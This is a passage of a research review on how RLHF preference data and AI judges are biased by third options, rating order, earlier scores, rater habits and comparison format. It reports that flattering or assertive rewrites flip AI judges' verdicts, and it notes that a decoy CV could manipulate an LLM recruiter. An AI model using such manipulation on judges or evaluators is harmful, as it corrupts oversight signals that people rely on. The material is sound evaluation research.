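Xu and colleagues turn this into an argument about RLHF. Suppose 60 percent of people like concise answers and 40 percent like detailed ones, and nobody minds which of two concise answers they get. A query contains two concise answers and one detailed answer, and each labeler picks a favorite. The people who like concise answers split evenly between the two, so each concise answer gets 30 percent of the choices and the detailed answer gets 40 percent.

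The reward model has to reproduce these shares with one score per answer. Because 40 is more than 30, it scores the detailed answer higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Training on that reward pushes the policy toward detailed answers, which most people like less. If the same people, with the same preferences, had compared only one concise and one detailed answer, the shares would have been 60 and 40 percent, and the concise answer's reward would have been higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

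The trouble grows with the number of answers in a query. Let ζ be the share of the starting model's answers that belong to the more popular type, and n the number of answers in each query. Xu and colleagues prove that with three or more answers, and enough data, training goes the wrong way if the share of people who prefer the popular type is below

(ζ − ζ^n) / (1 − ζ^n − (1 − ζ)^n)

The necessary majority is the popular type's average share of the answers in queries that contain both types. With two answers, each such query has one of each type, so any majority is enough. If the starting model produces the popular type 80 percent of the time, the necessary majority rises to 60 percent with three answers and 66 percent with four, and it approaches 80 percent as queries grow. A starting model that tends to write what most people want makes the error more likely, because the popular answers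 split the votes.

In the proof, the policy ends up producing the less popular type almost every time. That extreme result depends on an objective in which the weight of the reward, relative to the KL penalty, grows with the amount of data. With a fixed penalty and β = 1, a reward gap of 0.29 would multiply the odds of a detailed answer by only 4/3, though the shift would still be in the wrong direction.

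Xu and colleagues also tested the argument on real reward models, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 at more length. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the labelers, asking it for the best concise answer 30 percent of the time and the best informative answer 70 percent of the time. The simulated labelers chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70 percent of queries, both when they saw one answer from each model and when they saw one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. The one trained on sets of four did so in fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

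The demonstration is clear, but its case is deliberately simple. It reports results for one prompt, though the researchers say that others gave similar results. Its simulated labelers also have little reason to prefer one GPT-4 answer to another. Real answers of the same type differ in quality, so a good one would not split votes evenly with the others.

Xu and colleagues mention converting each choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices as a possible fix. Whether this works depends on what the labelers recorded. In the example with three answers, the conversion doesn't help if they marked only their favorite. Each concise answer would beat the detailed one in 30 percent of queries and lose to it in 40 percent, which gives the same wrong reward. If they ranked all three answers, each concise answer would beat the detailed one in 60 percent of queries, and the rewards would put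 the answers in the right order.

Two-answer queries can also cause problems with some training methods. Xu and colleagues examine inclusive learning, which uses the log of the policy's own probability for an answer as the reward instead of a separate reward model. Suppose people prefer one type of answer to another 60 percent of the time, and there are ten possible answers of the popular type. The method makes each popular answer 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. If there are also ten unpopular answers, the policy gives a popular answer 60 percent of the time, as intended. If there are a hundred unpopular answers, it does so only 13 percent of the time. Long answers have many more equivalent wordings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor long answers.

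### Decoys for language models

A developer can easily show many answers at once to a language model acting as a judge, and some models have been susceptible to decoys. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. For a nursing job, the target had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care. The competitor had six and three, and the decoy had two and five. They told the models that the two kinds of experience were equally important. Both models were strongly biased by the order of the candidates, so the researchers tried every order.

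Adding the decoy made both models more likely to hire the target for every job, except that GPT-4 showed no significant effect for mechanical engineers. GPT-4 showed an effect there too when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. A warning that explained the decoy effect, with an example and advice on avoiding it, made no reliable difference. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a job applicant could exploit a model used as a recruiter by submitting a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

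*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in choices among frying pans, phones, cars and properties, and found less uniform results. A decoy raised GPT-4's rate of choosing the target by 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product, but by only 5 points, which was not significant, when it was the cheaper one. Mistral-Instruct's rate rose 24 points for expensive targets and fell 3 points for cheaper ones. The pattern was reversed for Flan-T5, a model from Google, whose rate fell 18 points for expensive targets and rose 20 points for cheaper ones. Flan-T5 already chose the expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so that rate had little room to rise.

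All of these models are old, and the experiments gave them tables of numbers or something similar. The experiments show that a language model can have the bias, but they don't show that current models do when grading essays. A developer could check by adding a slightly worse copy of one answer to a set and seeing whether the judge's preference between the original answers changes. This test would suit judges that score a whole group of answers together, like the one in *AffectOmni*.

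### Choice models with context terms

A model can include the influence of third options instead of assuming that they don't matter. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, give an example in which an item's score is the average of the support it gets from each of the other items present. Item a gets support of 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d. Item b gets 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d. When the third item is c, a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.5. When it is d, a scores 0.4 and b scores 0.55, so the order reverses.

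Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network to learn such influences from data. They write the utility of option j in a set as

base value of j + effects of each other option on j + effects of each pair of other options on j + …

A decoy has a positive effect on the option that dominates it, and a near-duplicate has a negative effect on the option it resembles. Modeling the compromise effect requires a positive term for a pair of other options, because an option is in the middle only if there are others on both sides.

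One of their tests uses invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly when they are the only drinks. When Pepsi joins them, it takes 49 percent, Coke falls to 1 percent and 7-Up keeps its 50 percent. An IIA model can't describe this, but a context model can fit it with a large negative effect of Pepsi on Coke. On real records of how people around San Francisco travel to the shops, Zhang and colleagues found that adding the effects of larger groups to those of single options and pairs hardly improved the fit.

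Their model also predicted those trips better than a standard IIA model. This is weaker evidence of context effects than it looks, because people without a car have fewer ways to travel and may also have different tastes.

It would be convenient to fit such a model to preference data, discard the context terms and keep the base value as an absolute reward. Unfortunately, choices alone don't determine the base values. When people compare only j and k, the data reveal

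(base value of j + effect of k on j) − (base value of k + effect of j on k)

and any split between base values and effects that gives the same total fits equally well. Separating them requires an extra assumption. The Bradley-Terry model makes the simplest one, that all the effects are zero.

### Third answers in preference data

None of these experiments measured decoy effects in people who label AI answers. The human participants chose among products, gambles and snacks, and Xu and colleagues simulated their labelers. The experiments therefore leave open how strongly a weak third answer sways a labeler reading prose, though the results with pictures and drinks are a reason to expect a modest effect.

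Even when a query shows only two answers, an answer the labeler remembers from an earlier pair for the same prompt may act as a third option, much as recent offers influenced the monkeys in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. Showing each labeler only one pair per prompt would avoid this.

A third answer can also affect the reward when the developer pools the labelers' comparisons. Suppose people split evenly between answers A and B. They always prefer A to a flawed copy of A, but prefer B to that copy only 70 percent of the time, because some of them like the general approach that the copy shares with A. Huber and colleagues noted in 1982 that no single scale can represent preferences like these, because A and B would need equal scores, yet A would have to be much further above the copy than B is. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry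 scores imply that people prefer A to B about 62 percent of the time. Including the copy gives A a lead that it doesn't have in direct comparisons with B, even though no labeler saw all three answers together.

Rewards based on win rates have the same weakness. With only A and B in the group, each wins half the time. Adding the flawed copy raises A's average win rate to 75 percent and B's to only 60 percent. A policy that writes many answers to one prompt will often produce such near-copies, so a developer who uses win rates has good reason to remove the copies before counting wins.

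## What shifts a rating when the thing rated stays the same?

An answer's rating depends partly on things unrelated to its quality: who the judge is, what the judge has just scored and whether the judge has seen an earlier score. The rating still looks absolute because the judge scores one answer on a fixed scale, with no decoy shown beside it.

### The previous item in the queue

Anchoring pulls a judgment toward a number the judge saw earlier. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their estimates were 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Contrast works in the opposite direction, so a judge marks an answer lower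 after just reading an excellent one and higher after a terrible one.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both effects in language datasets that online workers had labeled. They fitted the equation

current rating = β0 + β1 × previous rating + β2 × true score + noise

If workers judged each item on its merits, the true score would explain the ratings, and β1, the weight on the previous rating, would be zero. A positive β1 means ratings move toward the previous one, as anchoring predicts, and a negative β1 means they move away from it, as contrast predicts. With a β1 of 0.1, for example, the same item would be rated 5 points higher after a 90 than after a 40. Mathur and colleagues used experts' labels as the true score or, for translations, the average rating from at least 15 workers.

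The table gives β1 for the more reliable workers on each task.

| Task | Form of the judgment | β1 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Two options | −0.17 | Away from the previous answer |
| Which of two events came first? | Two options | −0.57 | Away from the previous answer |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | Mostly 0 to 100 | −0.01 | No significant effect |
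| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100-point slider | +0.03 | Toward the previous rating |

The coefficients for the two-option tasks describe odds, so their size isn't comparable with the others. A β1 of −0.57 means that a worker's odds of choosing an option were only about 0.57 times as high after just choosing it as after just choosing the other one. This could reflect contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who expects the two answers to be equally common may feel, after giving one, that the other is due. The regression can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

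On the translation task, which most resembles rating an AI's answers, the effect was small. Raising the previous score by 50 points raised the next one by 1.5 points. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the same change raised it by almost 10. For the reliable workers, β1, the change in the next score per point of the previous one, fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at the start.

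Averaging over more workers didn't remove the influence of the previous translation, because every worker saw a batch in the same order. With one worker per sentence, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. With 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12. This comparison didn't adjust for translation quality, so part of the gap may be due to chance in the ordering. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that their errors differ and cancel out. They expect rankings of whole translation systems to be reliable even without this fix, but not scores of single sentences. A reward model learns from judgments of single answers, so the bias is a more serious problem for it than for system rankings.

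A developer can also choose what raters see first. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had 1,640 people score the sentiment of food or hotel reviews from 1 to 5. People who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores. This is a contrast effect, because scores shifted away from the opening reviews, though Toker and colleagues call it anchoring.

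Toker and colleagues then looked for opening reviews that would lead to accurate scores later. Their rules were to begin with a review that isn't extreme, follow it with a very negative one, and then show one near the middle of the scale, choosing second and third reviews that raters largely agree about. The rules came from a weak model, which was right only 61 percent of the time about whether a rater's error would be high or low, but they still reduced error. Excluding the error that whole-number scores make unavoidable, the average error was 0.58 points with no calibration, 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.47 after three chosen by the rules, so about a third of the gain came from having any warm-up at all. The same rules cut the error for hotel reviews by 24 percent, although they had been derived from food reviews.

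Ratings still depend on the comparison set after this kind of calibration, but all raters start with the same set and therefore with similar standards.

### Harsh raters and cautious raters

Raters also differ in how they use a scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) describes two common patterns. Severity is a tendency to give all work lower scores than other raters give work of the same quality. Centrality is a tendency to stay near the middle of the scale, for instance by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, which hides real differences in quality.

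Differences in rater severity can make equally good systems look unequal. Suppose every answer from systems A and B deserves a 5 out of 7, but a lenient rater gives each answer a 6 and a severe rater gives each a 4. If the lenient rater scores most of A's answers and the severe rater scores most of B's, A will have a higher average rating than B.

| System | Answers the lenient rater scores | Answers the severe rater scores | Mean rating |
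|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

System A leads by 1.2 points although its answers are no better. The data are enough to correct this, because each rater gave both systems the same score. If the lenient rater had scored only A and the severe rater only B, the means would have been 6 and 4, and no statistical method could have distinguished a harsh rater from a bad system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore stress that raters' assignments must overlap.

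A simpler correction is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. It would work in this example, and Mathur and colleagues did something similar with the translation ratings. But it makes each rating relative to the rater's other scores. A rater who happens to receive a strong batch will have a high average, and subtracting it will count against every answer in the batch.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, avoids this by estimating the quality of the answers and the habits of the raters together. For a given answer, criterion and rater, it assumes that

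ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for k

If an answer has quality 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0, a rater of severity 0 is e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely to call it "good" as "fair", while a rater of severity 1 is equally likely to choose either. The thresholds capture centrality, the tendency to give middle scores. A cautious rater moves up from low scores to middle ones easily but gives higher scores only to very good answers, so that rater's thresholds are far apart.

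Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 raters' scores for news summaries, which OpenAI had collected in early research on RLHF. T5 had the highest average rating among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two had received many of its scores from severe raters, including one who kept to the middle of the scale.

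The new ranking is less secure than the method because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a model covering all the systems and fitted one to each system separately. Each fit sets its own zero point, which makes the adjusted scores hard to compare between systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the analysis as a proof of concept, and it shows how much a ranking can depend on who did the rating.

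### Language models that see an earlier score

Many developers now use a language model as the judge. In some workflows, a model revises its answer until the judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may still contain the score from the last round. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether that earlier score affects the next one.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, each with one fixed answer of moderate to good quality. Eight models scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. In an intermediate condition, the prompt also presented the answer as a revision. The anchored condition added an attempt number and a prior score to this. The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information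 about the answer. They ran each combination of task, model and condition 100 times at each of four settings for output randomness. About 185,000 of the 192,000 evaluations gave usable scores.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Standardized change (Cohen's d) | Change in share of answers passing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
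| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The mean score fell by a statistically significant amount for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.3-70B, though, the fall was too small to matter as measured by Cohen's d, which divides the change by the typical spread of the judge's scores. Scores fell least on code review, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 on the other three tasks.

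It is less clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense, where a prior score of 1 should pull a judgment down further than a 3.9 does. On one creative writing task, the mean score GPT-4.1 gave fell from 5.00 to 4.36 in the anchored condition, but the model's shift from answering 5 to answering 4 was about as strong whatever the prior score. On a summarization task, each extra point on the prior score raised the score GPT-4.1 gave by about 0.27. The experiment used only failing prior scores, so it can't show whether a high one would pull judgments up.

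Part of the effect may therefore be a reaction to being told that an earlier judge had failed the answer. The models could not detect that the earlier score was random, so giving it some weight was reasonable. It is still a problem for a developer who wants an independent second rating, because an answer that improves after a bad first score would get too little credit for the improvement.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summarization task. With the ordinary prompt, scores were 0.43 points lower in the anchored condition than in the baseline condition. Requiring the model to analyze the answer step by step widened the gap to 0.63. When the model was warned to disregard prior scores, the gap was 0.46, although the size of the prior score no longer made a difference. The warning raised the anchored scores from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the baseline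 scores by slightly more, so a developer who looked only at the anchored scores might wrongly think that it had reduced the gap.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories. Showing it a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. With the warning, its accuracy was 74 percent whether or not it saw the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis again had no clear benefit.

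The judges in these tests are no longer the leading models, and newer ones may respond differently. The safest remedy, which doesn't depend on the model, is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt when the task doesn't require them, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend.

### Raters who may have no opinion

Correcting for order or severity makes sense only if the rater has an opinion to recover. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have one. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers that were close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

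In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should check for non-attitudes before they decide how to combine people's ratings. They looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people rated chatbot responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests.

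In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes because they could see no basis for a preference. For example, one person scored a stock greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

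The greeting's different scores may also reflect the responses shown with it. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the dataset, says that people rated responses from up to four models together in the opening turn of each conversation. The dataset's designers hid the slider's numbers to prevent anchoring, but people could still compare the responses on the screen. The same greeting may have been the worst of four one time and the best another time. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 are roughly what range normalization would produce for the worst, middle and best options in a set. If so, this person did have a preference, but it was relative to the other responses. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report which other responses appeared each time, so their analysis can't separate the two explanations.

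Seven pairs of the requests that people rated for harm were similar enough to compare, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of them equivalent in meaning. People's two scores for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person gave a 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a 0 to the same request in different words. Li and colleagues had shown each person the requests one at a time, in a different random order, so some of these gaps may be order effects, though a gap of 100 points looks more like a misreading or a slip.

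### What the filter removes

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of requests and moves the mean rating by over 13 points. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

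variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

A rater whose scores vary little within themes gets a low ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters at the median.

But requests on the same theme aren't equally harmful. Li and colleagues deliberately built a set of requests that range from benign to dangerous. Suppose a careful rater scores the five requests in every theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how dangerous they are, and would give the same scores next week. The variance within each theme is as large as the variance overall, so this rater's ratio is 1 or slightly more, and the filter would remove them. A careless rater gives every request about self-harm a 90 and every request about privacy a 30, without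 considering what the person is asking for. That rater's ratio is 0, so the filter would keep them.

This could also explain why the supposedly consistent raters were harsher. Someone who judges by topic will give a high harm score to a mild question about a grim subject. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the correlation as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. Nobody can tell from the data which reading is right, because the true harm scores are unknown.

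The headline numbers are also larger than the effect of the filter. The 13 points are the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves, and dropping one half of the raters moves the overall mean by only about half that, or 6.6 points. To measure the effect on verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together these are 28 of the 150 requests, or just under 19 percent, which is probably the source of the 18.6 percent. Removing the inconsistent raters would then have changed about 11 percent of the verdicts. Even that is probably more than a developer would see in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose mostly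 borderline requests, where a small shift can change the majority.

The result therefore reflects the filter more than the annotators. A plausible rule for cleaning data can make the training signal noticeably stricter without anyone intending it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

They also suggest a more direct check, having raters score 5 to 8 percent of their items twice with at least 20 other items in between, which they estimate would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost. A developer could learn more from this check by keeping the neighboring answers the same for half of the repeats and changing them for the rest. A rater with no stable opinion would give varying scores in both halves, while one who judges each answer against its neighbors would vary mainly where the neighbors had changed.

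## Is it safer to ask for ratings or for comparisons?

Each format protects against different errors. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale, and language models acting as judges usually match human preferences better when they see two answers together. But a confident or flattering style sways these judges more when they compare answers than when they rate each one alone. A promising compromise is to have the judge assess each answer alone and then compare them.

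The usual case for comparisons starts from differences between raters. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) avoids absolute scores because they are subjective and their scales inconsistent. When a severe rater scores one answer and a lenient rater scores another, the worse answer can come out ahead. If one rater compares the two, that rater's severity cancels out:

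(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

A rater's severity also cancels out when the same rater scores both answers and the developer uses only the difference between the scores. So severity is a reason to prefer comparisons mainly when different people score different answers. It is a weaker reason with AI judges, since one model can score every answer.

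*Who can we trust?* (2026) adds that comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments. The first claim is about reliability, which is whether the judge would give the same judgment again, and the second is about validity, which is whether the judgment is right. A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, one who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but often wrong.

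### Are comparisons more repeatable?

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how reliably AI judges can tell which AI systems write better answers. Some of the error averages out over many questions, but a judge's particular liking for certain systems does not. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges' liking for particular systems)

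A value of 1 would mean that all judges find the same differences between systems. For ratings on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, the limit was 0.798 with current judges. For comparisons it was 0.986, though that estimate rests on only 11 systems. Anand showed each pair in both orders, which was important because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a larger difference than the typical improvement in win rate reported in published papers.

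Verdicts on single pairs are less steady. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times in each format. On average, 13.6 percent of the comparisons went against the majority verdict for their pair. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so some inconsistency was reasonable. A majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-repeat verdict 95 percent of the time.

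### Does the grading scale matter?

A developer who prefers ratings can try to choose a better scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six AI judges score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on each. Agreement between the students' average scores and the models' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

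These differences were modest, and the best scale varied by task. On MT-Bench, whose answers most resemble those that developers train on, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale (0.570) and lower on the 0–5 scale (0.517). Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so even that ranking is uncertain.

The task affected agreement much more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between students and AI judges was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, far higher than on MT-Bench. The AI judges also agreed with one another less than the students did on MT-Bench, where the reliability of their average score was 0.632, compared with 0.899 for the students. Pooling all six benchmarks hides this weakness, because it gives the AI judges a reliability of 0.944.

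Better instructions may help more than a different rating scale. Anand replaced a generic 0–5 scoring guide with MT-Bench's instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. All three changed together, so it's unclear which one made the difference.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen people rated answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them in pairs. GPT-3.5 did both. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as ties. The converted ratings differed from the direct comparisons on 59 percent of 500 pairs for people and 58 percent of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5.

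Most of the disagreements between the two formats involved a tie in one and a winner in the other. People picked opposite winners in only 14 percent of pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so in 9 percent.

People also disagree with each other when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Under the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons agree about 63 percent of the time. The first figure is for one person against a panel and the second is for one panel against another, so they aren't quite comparable. Still, ordinary disagreement between people probably explains much of the 59 percent.

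The annotators' written explanations suggest that they attended to different things when comparing answers than when rating them individually. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and wording. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred a rambling one, and one of them called the alternative "kind of boring". People who saw the rambling answer alone gave it an average of 2 out of 7 for breaking the rules, while the other answer got a 4. In another case, all three people who compared two descriptions of a video game series chose the more detailed one. Someone who rated it alone noticed that it just copied the text in the prompt.

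In both examples, people who saw one answer checked it against the task, while people who saw two looked for differences between them. This is a plausible hypothesis, but it rests on a few selected examples. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which raters favor dense answers and people making comparisons favor accurate ones.

The format also changed which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

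| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +5.3 |
| Ratings | +4.3 | +5.0 |

The difference in the bottom row is too small to mean much by itself. But with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and a different type of reward model, each kind of training beat the other by 3 to 6 points when the evaluation matched its format. This also happened when the researchers converted the ratings to comparisons before training, so the training formula was not the cause. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement.

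### How style misleads AI judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether the format affects how easily style misleads AI judges. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change facts or correct errors. The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. The table gives the averages for four open-weight judges.

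| Style added to the losing answer | Flips in comparisons | Flips in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The order of the answers can't explain the gap, because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results. Their explanation is that putting two answers side by side amplifies small differences in tone.

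A second test supports this. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed every formatting rule in a prompt, and the researchers made a restyled copy of each. They told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. The ratings tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, but the comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent. When two answers are equally good, style is the main difference left, so a slight preference for confident prose can decide a comparison even when it is too weak to change a rating.

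Ratings could also be less affected by style only because they miss small differences between answers. A judge who gives everything a 6, for example, would never change which answer it prefers. To test this, the researchers wrote answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules and made them more assertive. The two larger judges still rated the answer that followed the rules higher about as often as before. Their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules. This is the study's best evidence that ratings can be more valid than comparisons.

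By contrast, the 35 percent figure isn't an error rate, because MT-Bench answers have no automatic check for correctness and some of the rewrites may have been better explanations. The test also lacked a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how many flips rewording alone causes.

Comparisons allow another kind of inconsistency. A judge may prefer answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 8 to 11 percent of cases with two Llama 3 judges. Fixed ratings of the three answers cannot produce this inconsistency, because numbers can always be put in order.

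### Judging each answer alone before comparing

The advantage of ratings depends on how misleading the answers are. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on two sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench. In each adversarial pair, the worse answer looked polished but didn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, including when the judges used PREPAIR, the researchers' proposed remedy.

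| Judge | Adversarial: ratings | Adversarial: comparisons | Adversarial: PREPAIR | Ordinary: ratings | Ordinary: comparisons | Ordinary: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

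On ordinary pairs, these four judges did better with comparisons, although a small Llama model did better with ratings. Ratings may have done worse on MT-Bench partly because they produced too many ties, but comparisons also did better by 4 to 12 points on another set of ordinary pairs whose human verdicts contained no ties. In *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native-sounding answers are in 47 languages, AI judges identified the preferred answer up to 18 percentage points more accurately when they saw both answers together, even with detailed scoring guides.

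On adversarial pairs, ratings beat comparisons by 16 points with GPT-3.5 but only 2 with GPT-4o, so the problem may be mostly gone in stronger models. Tripathi and colleagues found no such trend, however, since their 70-billion-parameter judges flipped about as often as their 3-billion-parameter ones. Neither team tested models as capable as today's, so developers should check their own judge.

The judges often chose the worse answer even though they described its flaw. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly identified the worse answer's weakness. In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many applications and the other described a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 chose the list for its breadth when comparing the two, but when it assessed the list alone, it pointed out that the instruction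 was to give a single example.

In PREPAIR, the judge first writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then uses both assessments to pick a winner. This improved accuracy on adversarial pairs for every model, by 18 points for GPT-3.5 but by less than one point for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by about 3 points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Asking the judge to discuss the answers one at a time with both in view helped most models much less, so assessing them separately seems to matter. The method takes extra computation, though a developer can reuse an answer's assessment in several comparisons.

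### People who miss a swapped choice

Both of those studies tested only AI judges. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they saw the selected answer on a new page and were asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that said the person had selected it.

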